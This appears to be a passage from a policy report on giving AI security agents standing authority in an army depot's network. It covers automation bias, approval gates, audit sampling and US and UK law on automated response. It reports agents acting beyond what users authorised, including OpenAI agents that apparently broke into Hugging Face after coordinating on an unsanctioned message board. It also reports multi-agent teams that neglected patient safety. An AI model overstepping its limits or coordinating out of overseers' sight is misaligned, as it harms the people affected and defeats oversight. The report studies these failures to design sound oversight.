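People who work with automated advice tend to rely on it too much and discount evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Studies of security staff are therefore more useful here than studies of people in general.

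Bono's experiment comes closest to the conditions of an operations centre. Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups and had them judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group worked without AI. The second saw the verdicts and reasoning of Microsoft's phishing agent, and how often it was right. The third worked through the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI had sorted them. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some of its verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

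| Email | Wrong answers without the agent | Wrong answers with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, and the agent flagged it | 18% | 12% |
| Phishing, but the agent cleared it | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, and the agent cleared it | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, but the agent flagged it | 48% | 54% |

The agent's verdict made a statistically significant difference only for emails the agent cleared. Correct verdicts helped analysts, but when the verdict was wrong, they missed nearly three times as many phishing emails as analysts working alone.

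The bottom row matters most for an approval gate. If the duty analyst made errors at the same rate, 100 mistaken requests to disable an account would lead to 54 approvals. At 10 hours of lost work per approval, the depot would lose 540 hours, compared with 1,000 without the gate. The gate is worth having, but it would stop only about half of the mistakes. The true share could be higher or lower, since each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email and those emails probably looked suspicious to begin with.

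Bono, who works for Microsoft, recommends that the agent close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. With the shorter queue and the agent's explanations, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. But they also caught 54 per cent of the phishing emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. If an agent wrongly clears 20 of every 100 phishing emails, closing them automatically lets through about 11 that an analyst would have caught. That may be acceptable for a company short of staff, but it is harder for an army to accept, because its attacker may need only one email to succeed.

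A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) illustrates the same cost. It used 73 attack cases and compared two ways of handling them:

| | A person reviews every alert | A model isolates or closes, and a person handles the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful actions per day | Not reported | 2 |

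According to the paper, part of the downside of automation comes from attacks that the model closed as harmless. The simulated review times were for working hours, so the comparison doesn't cover nights or weekends. Even so, closing an alert should have its own row in the matrix, because nobody is likely to look at a closed alert again. The row is easy to leave out because closing an alert changes nothing on the network. A survey of the research, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), finds that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations.

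### Cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which future officers resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. It compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

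When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. The paper's headline rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are about half as large, apparently because they include rounds where the advice was correct. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser was described as extensively tested. This suggests that an approval screen should show how often the agent has been right on this network.

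The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so this would mean they rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes many rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that soldiers distrust AI.

The cadets could check the advice against a picture, but a duty analyst deciding about the clerk's account has only indirect evidence. Military training does not rule out serious errors either. In 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft.

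### Long queues and unclear requests

Reviewers become less reliable as they handle more approval requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

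Anthropic was using these results to justify making the automated check its default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than an analyst who is responsible for a login server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and warns against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The low human score still matters, because the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

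Time pressure can make errors larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7 per cent of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further off when they were rushed. Attackers may also try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

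Even a rested reviewer can't judge a request that doesn't explain its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The depot's approval screen should therefore say "this will stop the loading office printing orders" rather than just name a machine. Dotterrer and colleagues add that operators need to know why an agent acted before they can judge whether to intervene.

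The approval rate can help show whether people are checking requests before approving them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests, which may be reasonable if nearly all of them are safe. If the depot's agent asked to disable an account after every alert, most of its requests would be mistaken, and a duty analyst who approved 97 per cent of them would almost certainly not be checking them.

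### Whether agents can check each other

Agents could take over some of the checking, but teams of agents can be less careful than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose what to give up. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times.

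With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An official therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

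This seems to be partly because each agent kept to its own piece of the work. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts and knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgement.

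Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. A group chat helped with some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and power to change any part of it, worked better. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. Catching more cases also meant treating more patients, at greater cost.

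The Army's teams of agents could use a similar role, with one agent watching the combined effect of everything the team did during an incident. If that agent could change anything, one account would hold every permission, and an attacker could hijack it. Letting the agent hold any request until a person has reviewed it is safer and may be enough, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version. The software must still enforce the limits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, which is evidence that stated limits alone do not bind agents.

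### Alternatives to approving every step

**Approving a plan.** A person could approve the agent's plan for a whole incident. For the depot, the plan might be to isolate the workstation, search for other machines that contacted the foreign server, and isolate no more than three of them. The reviewer would then see the steps together, which partly answers the objection about accumulated harm. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, so they probably read plans more carefully. But they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, and Anthropic did not test whether people notice a dangerous plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people working with AI assistants, warns that a model's plan may look good and still be wrong. An agent may also change its plan as it learns more, so the decision point should send any step outside the approved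 plan back to the reviewer.

**Capping the total effect.** A cap is the most dependable of these measures because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. No experiment reported here tests one, but the case for it is mostly arithmetic. The cap should limit the number of commands and also protect what the depot needs to keep running. For example, the agent could be allowed to isolate workstations as long as three in the loading office still work, a rule that would have saved the convoy. Such a rule works only if the mission owner knows which machines matter and keeps the list up to date.

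**Sampling past actions.** Steve Tidwell, a security manager in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that people can't audit reasoning at machine speed and should audit the agent's guardrails instead of each transaction. The article offers no data, but the chance that a sample includes a bad action is easy to calculate. If an agent takes 700 actions in a week and 7 are indefensible, a random sample of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the 7, and a sample of 200 about 90 per cent. At 2.3 minutes each, reviewing 200 would take one analyst nearly eight hours, and the analyst might still miss the bad ones. Sampling also happens too late to prevent harm, so it suits reversible actions.

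The centre could test its duty analysts in a similar way, by slipping a few harmless but clearly wrong requests into the approval queue each month and counting how many they refuse. If the analysts approve most of these requests, the commander should stop treating their approval as a safeguard.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who would read five requests a day carefully will start approving them by habit when there are five hundred. Sending more decisions to people can therefore make a system less safe. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports this, but even early on they refused only 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, so reserving people for a few decisions is not enough by itself.

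In Yan's study, some participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They received 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who reviewed every action. Some of that difference may arise because cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer requests. But the group with standing rules also blocked a smaller share of all overreaching actions, by 20 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. An authority matrix has the same weakness if most of its rows require the duty analyst's approval.

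People who rarely step in may also do it badly. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a review of earlier experiments in which more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks and having them practise regularly without AI. The incident response lead could, for example, handle a simulated login server intrusion every few months without the agent's help.

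### The National Defense University's five levels

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, set out what people should do at each level of autonomy. The views are their own and not official policy. In simplified form, their table is:

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Makes the decision | Interpret and validate the output |
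| Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Keeps primary authority but relies partly on the AI | Question its assumptions and logic |
| Supervisory | Carries out tasks within set limits | Oversees and can intervene | Fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews |
| Conditional | Chooses and carries out actions within a defined mission | Sets the design and authorisation beforehand | Built-in ethical constraints and clear accountability |
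| High autonomy | Directs itself in complex environments | Provides strategic oversight away from the action | Institutional control, testing before use and limits in doctrine |

Annett and Giordano argue in the first part of their essay that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, and that its ranking of options can shape a decision before anyone reviews it. Bono's analysts missed more phishing emails after the agent had cleared them, which is some evidence for this. The table is also right to vary people's work by level, since asking a person to judge every action is pointless if the action takes two seconds.

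An official could not apply the table directly, however. It gives no review times, error rates or workloads, so two operations centres could both claim to have "enforced reviews" even if one checks every isolation within ten minutes and the other looks at a monthly summary. It also assigns one level to a whole system, while the depot's agent needs different levels for workstations and servers. The labels could also cause mistakes, because "supervised" in Zeltser's scale means a person approves each action first, but a "supervisory" system in this table can carry out tasks while a person watches.

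It works better as a list of questions to answer for each row. For workstation isolation, the depot could turn "enforced reviews" into a rule that the on-call lead checks every isolation within 30 minutes and the agent loses its grant if two checks in a week are late. An auditor could tell from the tickets whether anyone had followed the rule.

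## The law on automated response inside government networks

An auditor can tell from the tickets whether the on-call lead checked each isolation in time, but not whether the army had the legal power to isolate the machine. The army usually has that power inside its own network, because most computer crimes consist of doing something to a computer without its owner's permission. An owner therefore has wide freedom to disconnect a machine, lock people out of it or switch it off, but less freedom to read what people write on it, because the supply clerk and the clerk's correspondents have rights that don't depend on who owns the machine.

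### A duty to respond

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes agency heads responsible for protecting their systems and requires them to prepare for attacks. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, each agency must have incident procedures, which "may include using automated tools" and must reduce the risk "before substantial damage is done". This is probably as close as FISMA comes to a legal basis for a standing grant. The provision doesn't require a person to approve each action, and a response delayed over a weekend would hardly satisfy it. But Congress wrote those words years before anyone built agents on language models, so they support a fixed playbook more strongly than software that chooses its own steps.

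Protecting a system under FISMA includes protecting it from disruption, and agencies must plan to keep their operations running. An agent that wrongly shut down the login server would therefore cause harm that the agency head has a duty to prevent. FISMA's definition of an incident includes violations of security policy, so if an agent acted outside its matrix, the agency might have to handle that action as an incident. It would then have to notify the federal incident centre and, for a major incident, tell Congress within seven days.

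CISA can order civilian agencies to act, but its orders have limits that affect automation. According to the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, an emergency directive can require only "lawful action", so it can't authorize an action that would otherwise be unlawful. It must also state its reasons and duration and use the least intrusive means possible. Binding operational directives set more lasting rules. In June 2026, for example, CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest.

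The Secretary of Homeland Security can authorise the use of federal intrusion-prevention tools to protect an agency's systems if a threat is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow. The Secretary must first decide that the threat outweighs the harm the tools would be likely to cause, and notify the agency's head. The statute forbids the Secretary to delegate this power, so an authority matrix could not grant it to anyone else in advance.

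CISA probably can't give orders to the depot, because its directives don't apply to Defense Department systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on the department's mission, and a network that moves an army's supplies very likely qualifies. The directives don't apply to national security systems either, but an unclassified supply network may not be one, because the definition excludes some routine business applications, including logistics. The army has a duty to protect the network in either case, because the U.S. Code's *National security systems* places a similar duty on the heads of agencies that run such systems.

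### Recording the workstation's traffic

The Wiretap Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to intentionally intercept an electronic communication unless an exception applies. It binds government employees as well as private citizens. Intercepting means acquiring the contents of a message, and most courts require that this happen while the message is in transit. The foreign server's address is not content, so the depot's firewall can block it without risking a violation. Recording the workstation's encrypted messages is legally riskier, because their contents are arguably still covered even if nobody can read them yet.

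Three exceptions in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) matter most to a defender.

Government staff may intercept a communication if one party to it has consented beforehand. A clerk is a party to every message they send or receive, so the clerk's consent is enough even if the correspondents never gave theirs. But the clerk isn't a party to messages between an intruder's malware and its controller, so the clerk's consent doesn't cover them.

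**Provider protection.** People who work for the operator of a communications service may intercept messages in the normal course of their work when necessary to run the service or protect the operator's rights or property. The army operates its own network, so its administrators can use this exception. It fits recording the suspicious traffic from one workstation for a few hours much better than it fits having the agent keep a copy of every email in the depot in case one proves useful.

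**Computer trespassers.** Congress added this exception in 2001 to cover intruders, who have usually not consented to interception. Government investigators may intercept an intruder's communications if the computer's owner or operator authorises it, the investigation is lawful, the investigators have reasonable grounds to think the contents are relevant to the investigation, and the interception does not pick up anyone else's communications.

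An agent could easily break the last condition by recording everything that passed through the workstation, because that would include the clerk's messages. It would have to record only the connection to the foreign server. The exception also requires an actual trespasser, so it would not cover most of the depot's alerts, which are false alarms. The definition of a trespasser excludes anyone the owner knows to have a contract for access, so a disloyal contractor with a valid account would usually not count.

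Standing authority to record traffic should rest on the consent and provider-protection exceptions. The trespasser exception is more useful later, when investigators have evidence that someone broke in.

### Login banners and the Fourth Amendment

Users of military networks usually consent to monitoring through a login banner. Before logging in to a Defense Department computer, they must accept a notice that the government monitors and intercepts communications on the system for purposes including network defence, and may inspect and seize stored data at any time. Accepting the notice makes the user the consenting party that the Wiretap Act requires.

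The banner also weakens a claim under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, even when the government is acting as an employer. The Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987) that a public employer can search for a work-related reason without a warrant if the search is reasonable in purpose and scope. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a city read a police officer's messages on a city pager to find out whether the pager's monthly limit was too low. The Court found the search reasonable, partly because the city looked at only two months of messages and removed those sent off duty. It did not decide whether the officer had a right to expect privacy on the pager.

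A monitoring banner doesn't make every search lawful. In *United States v. Long* (2006), investigators asked a Marine Corps network administrator to retrieve a lance corporal's emails, which turned out to discuss drug use. The military's highest court ruled the search unlawful even though the lance corporal had clicked through a banner about monitoring. The banner suggested that monitoring was for maintaining the system, but the investigators wanted evidence of a crime. The department later rewrote the banner to mention law enforcement, so the same search might well be lawful today. Officials should still check what the user agreed to, who is searching, and why.

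Even the current banner does not treat logging in as consent to searches of privileged messages to or from a lawyer, psychotherapist or member of the clergy for a misconduct, criminal or counterintelligence investigation. An agent usually can't tell that a message is privileged without reading some of it.

In 2009, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed EINSTEIN 2, a system that automatically compared federal agencies' internet traffic with patterns from known attacks. It concluded that the scanning was lawful if the agencies used suitable banners or user agreements. That opinion supports using an agent to search mailboxes for a known malicious attachment. It offers less support for using an agent to read a whole mailbox and form a view of its owner, because EINSTEIN 2 only looked for matches.

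### A working password as permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, to exceed authorised access, or to damage a computer intentionally without authorisation. The owner's authorisation makes isolating the workstation lawful, and a signed row of the matrix is good evidence that the owner gave it.

The meaning of "exceeds authorised access" matters for the agent's old phishing-removal credential, which also opens every mailbox in the depot. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant had not broken this statute when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down, meaning whether a person may enter that part of the system at all, regardless of motive.

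If a working credential is enough to make access authorised, an agent that uses one to read the clerk's mail without a grant doesn't exceed authorised access. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether written policies can too. If policies count, the "no grant" entry in the mailbox row might be enough to make the reading unauthorised. A commander can avoid relying on this unsettled question by withdrawing the credential.

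Passing this test would not be enough to make reading the emails lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* notes that unlawful access to emails might also violate statutes such as the Wiretap Act. Stored mail falls mainly under the Stored Communications Act, which exempts access authorised by the mail provider. An army that runs its own mail server can give that authorisation, but it is less clear who the provider is when a commercial company hosts the mail.

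### Contractors and defensive measures

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency CISA, is best known for encouraging companies to share information about threats. Its section of the U.S. Code titled *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* also lets private entities monitor their own systems and run "defensive measures" on them, notwithstanding any other law. They can do the same on a federal system only if an authorised federal representative consents in writing.

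The army's own staff don't need this permission to defend the army's network, but a contractor operating the agent does. The written consent given to the contractor should cover both monitoring and defensive measures, and list the same actions as the matrix. Otherwise the matrix could authorise the agent to isolate workstations when the contractor has consent only to read logs.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a defensive measure as anything applied to an information system that detects, prevents or mitigates a "known or suspected" threat. The definition sets no confidence threshold, so an alert that is 9 per cent likely to be right could support isolating a workstation. The official who signs that row of the authority matrix has to set the threshold.

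The definition excludes any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system that belongs to someone who hasn't consented. Without this exclusion, a company could break into a stranger's computer on suspicion alone and cite an Act that overrides other laws. The stranger may well be innocent, because attackers often work through rented or hijacked machines. The word "substantially" allows minor effects. For example, if the firewall blocks the foreign server, the server's customer can no longer reach the depot, but the server still works.

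The exclusion can also apply to mistakes made inside the depot. If a contractor's agent erases a printer server there that belongs to a leasing company, the erasure isn't a defensive measure unless the leasing company agreed to it. The Act's liability protection covers only monitoring and the sharing of threat information, not running defensive measures. A contractor with permission to isolate machines can therefore still face a claim for isolating the wrong ones.

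As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force but is due to expire on 11 December. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, let it lapse again for several days in early 2026, and then renewed it until the end of September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to the current expiry date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Industry groups want Congress to use the defence authorisation bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*,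 2026).

A lapse would not make it illegal for a contractor to isolate the depot's workstation, because the army's consent would still count as authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the contractor would lose the lapsed law's override of other laws and its protection for new monitoring. A matrix that depends on a contractor should therefore list a second legal basis for each row, such as the contract itself.

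### Where the network ends

All of this is simplest when the army owns both the machine and the cable it uses, but that isn't the case for several kinds of equipment on or near the logistics network.

FISMA covers systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, but not the contractor's other systems. If a trucking company hosts the depot's booking system, the army must make sure it is secure, but FISMA gives the army no role in securing the company's payroll server next to it. CISA's directives reach contractors only indirectly. Directive 26-04 doesn't apply to them, according to the law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run agency systems. An agent's power to isolate the booking server should likewise come from the contract.

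In a commercial cloud, the agency typically controls its own accounts and virtual machines, while the provider owns the physical computers. The agent can disconnect the agency's virtual machine but not the physical computer it runs on, which other customers may be using. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that sets security rules for cloud services used by federal agencies, is making new rules on finding and fixing flaws mandatory by 7 December to match Directive 26-04. Those rules require the provider to fix its own flaws but don't give a customer's agent any power over the provider's equipment.

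If a soldier's own phone has an army mail app, the army can cut the app off from the mail server because it owns the server. Erasing the phone is riskier, even if the soldier signed an agreement that mentions erasure. In *Rajaee v. Design Tech Homes* (2014), a Texas employer had remotely wiped a former employee's phone, including his personal photographs. The employee lost his claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Stored Communications Act, partly because the court found that losing photographs did not qualify as a loss under the first statute. An army cannot rely much on that ruling, because it must also comply with the Fourth Amendment's limits on seizures. An automated agent should be able to remove at most the work data.

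An ally's supply system may also connect to the depot. American orders do not apply to the ally's machines, which are subject to the ally's own interception law. The agent can close the army's end of the connection and pass on the alert, but it needs consent from someone with authority at the ally's end to change a setting there.

Medical and safety equipment raises a different problem, because the army may own it. The 2015 Act counts industrial control systems as information systems, so disconnecting a fire alarm panel could qualify as a defensive measure. That wouldn't excuse the army if the alarm then failed to sound. The grant should exclude such equipment by name, which requires an inventory that identifies it correctly. An official shouldn't assume that the inventory is right. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that, according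 to government auditors, federal agencies have not met mandated security steps for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

### Evidence and records

An agent could clean an infected workstation by erasing it and reinstalling its software. Erasing the data can be unlawful even on a machine the army owns, because the data may be a government record or evidence.

Federal agencies may destroy records only under disposal rules approved by the National Archives, and they must report unauthorised destruction. If the only copy of a signed fuel receipt is on a clerk's workstation, automatically wiping the workstation destroys a record. This is a crime only if it is wilful, but an official who signs a matrix row allowing automatic wipes, knowing that workstations hold such files, would find it harder to call the loss an accident.

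Evidence can include a workstation's memory as well as records. Once the government expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. Anyone who destroys evidence to obstruct an investigation commits a crime. Many defence contractors must also keep images of affected systems for at least 90 days after they report an incident. A standing rule that deletes data on a timer should therefore stop as soon as a lawyer or investigator orders the data kept, and the decision point needs a way to receive that order.

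During a 2025 hacking campaign against Cisco firewalls, CISA's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* (2025) required agencies to copy the memory of certain devices and submit it for analysis. If the analysis showed a compromise, they had to disconnect the device immediately but leave it powered on. A sensible-looking playbook that shut down suspicious firewalls would have broken the order and destroyed the evidence in memory. It might not have removed the intruder either, since CISA later described malware from the campaign that can survive patches and reboots.

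Directive 26-04 raises the same issue for routine patching, because it requires forensic analysis after some patches, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). Before restarting a machine, an agent with permission to patch should save whatever the analysts will need. For the depot, the safe order is to isolate the workstation, copy its memory and disk, and then let a person decide whether to erase it.

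### How British law differs

British law reaches similar results for equipment but is stricter about messages. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a message can still count as being in the course of transmission while the system stores it, even after it has arrived. Reading the clerk's stored mail can therefore be interception in Britain, whereas most American courts would treat it as access to stored data. Consent is also harder to rely on, because Britain generally requires it from both the sender and the recipient unless the authorities have a separate surveillance authorisation. The clerk's agreement alone would not cover a message from a supplier.

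The Act makes up for this with special rules for network operators. A person with the right to control a private network commits no crime by intercepting messages on it, and neither does someone acting with that person's consent. But the sender or recipient can still sue unless the operator had lawful authority. Regulations from 2018 give government departments and businesses that authority for purposes such as detecting unauthorised use and keeping the system working. The operator must make all reasonable efforts to tell users that it may intercept their communications. A British depot would therefore also need a login banner to notify users, but its authority to intercept would come from the regulations, not from users' consent as in America.

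Public bodies in Britain must also respect private life and correspondence under the Human Rights Act 1998. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his messages, including some to his fiancée and brother. The court asked whether the employer had given clear advance notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. By those criteria, an agent that searches for one attachment is much easier to justify than one that reads everything.

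The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access data without authority, and a more serious offence to impair a computer or block access to data without authority. Isolating a workstation blocks access, so the defender relies on the consent of whoever is responsible for the machine. A written matrix serves the same purpose in Britain as in America.

Britain and the United States may differ on the agent's mail credential. In a 1999 case about extradition to the United States, the House of Lords considered an American Express employee who could open any customer's account on her computer but was authorised to open only those assigned to her. The Lords held that her access to the other accounts was unauthorised. By that reasoning, permission to remove phishing messages doesn't extend to reading the clerk's correspondence, even though the credential works for both. An improper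 purpose alone may not make access unauthorised, however, because two police officers who had obtained car records for private reasons had earlier escaped liability under the same Act. The British test is closer to an authority matrix than the American one, because it depends on what kind of access the responsible person allowed.

### Questions no court has answered

No American or British court appears to have ruled on an AI agent that defended its own operator's network. The statutes don't mention such agents, which so far appear mainly in policy memoranda. The nearest dispute concerns an outside agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because Perplexity's agent shopped in customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The question of whose permission counts seldom arises when one army owns both the agent and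 the network.

The law is unsettled on whether an agent intercepts a message if no person ever reads it. In Britain, interception requires that the content become available to a person. An agent that read an email and reported only "malicious" might not be intercepting it, but one that also copied a sentence from the email into the ticket would be. American law offers less support for this distinction. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims that Google had illegally intercepted Gmail messages by scanning them automatically. An army would be unwise to assume that its software can lawfully read any message as long as no person sees the content.

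It is also unclear how courts would treat a software agent that exceeded the authority it was given. The Wiretap Act's provider exception protects an operator's "officer, employee, or agent", and "agent" there means someone who legally acts on the operator's behalf. A court would probably treat the software as the operator's tool, like a firewall, and ask whether the staff who ran it qualified for the exception. Crimes that require intent or knowledge are harder to apply. If the software opened 300 mailboxes without being told to, perhaps nobody intended the access, although an official who had ignored earlier warnings would be in a weaker position.

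Someone injured by a mistaken shutdown could try to sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers negligence by government employees. An automated agent isn't an employee, so the claimant would have to show that a person had configured or supervised it carelessly. The government could answer that deciding how much to automate was a policy choice, for which the Act often gives it immunity. The ticket and the signed row of the authority matrix would be important evidence for both sides.

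Consent may also have untested limits. A clerk who accepted a monitoring banner in 2024 may not have expected software to summarise every message in the mailbox. The banner's wording is broad enough to cover this, but a judge might still find its scope unreasonable.

### The depot's five internal responses

The law permits more automation here than the matrix does. In the ordinary setting, the matrix requires a person to approve disabling the account or shutting down the login server. The table assumes that the army owns the equipment.

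| Response | Could the law allow a standing grant? | Legal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Block the server's address | Yes | The firewall acts on the address and doesn't record what the messages contain |
| Isolate the workstation | Yes | The machine stays switched on, the agent erases nothing, and the inventory doesn't list it as medical or safety equipment |
| Disable the user's account | Yes | The agent suspends the account but deletes no mail or files, and any disciplinary decision is left to people |
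| Shut down the login server | Yes, with stricter conditions | Someone has planned how essential work will continue, the agent saves the memory first, and no order requires the server to stay on |
| Read the user's mailbox | Only for a narrow search | The banner covers the search, the purpose is network defence, and the agent sees only matching messages |

The conditions for the login server could defeat the purpose of automating its shutdown. Copying a large server's memory takes time, and an intruder may still be active in the meantime. Disconnecting the server from the network is usually better because it stops the intruder sooner and preserves the memory. The matrix could give disconnection its own row.

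Reading a mailbox raises more legal questions than isolating a workstation. Whether an isolation is lawful depends mainly on who owns the machine and what the agent does to it. The army's ownership of the mail server settles only some of the questions about reading mail, because whether someone may lawfully read a message can also depend on their purpose. The mailbox also contains messages from people outside the army, and may contain a letter to the clerk's lawyer or a complaint to an inspector general.

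"Read the user's mailbox" is therefore too broad for one row of the matrix. The agent could have a standing grant to search the depot's mailboxes for the fingerprint of the file that the analysts think infected the workstation, because that search is close to what EINSTEIN 2 did and the banner covers it. If the search finds nothing and the analysts want to read the clerk's messages from the hour before the first alert, the duty analyst should ask a lawyer, who could answer the same night if on call, to approve a written request stating the purpose and the period.

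If anyone suspects that the clerk helped the intruder, the search becomes an investigation of a person, and the operations centre should hand it to investigators before the agent opens anything. To help keep the security search separate from such an investigation, the fingerprint search should return only a message number and a mailbox, not the text. If the clerk has also been writing to a friend about selling army fuel, the agent never sees the message, which avoids a later dispute about whether it was allowed to.

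## The law on acting against computers outside those networks

The army may isolate its own workstation because it owns the machine. It doesn't own the foreign server that the workstation contacts, and neither the hosting company nor its customer has agreed to let the army act against it. In the United States, disabling that server would require approval from the President or from an official acting under delegated presidential authority. The action would also have to comply with international law. Whether it does often depends on who directs the attacker, and no alert contains that information.

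### The edge of the defended network

Joint Publication 3-12, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for cyberspace operations, divides defensive operations into "internal defensive measures", which take place inside the defended network, and "response actions", which take place outside it without the permission of the affected system's owner. Under the 2018 edition, a response action needs a properly coordinated military order and careful attention to its scope and to the rules of engagement. Some response actions may do enough damage to count as a use of force.

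The test is which machine a step acts on, and some steps fall closer to the line than they first appear.

| Step | What it acts on | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic to the foreign server | The army's firewall | Internal |
| Redirect the malware's messages to a decoy that the army runs | The army's own network | Internal |
| Ask the hosting company to suspend its customer | The company's server, by the company's own choice | Not a response action, because the owner consents |
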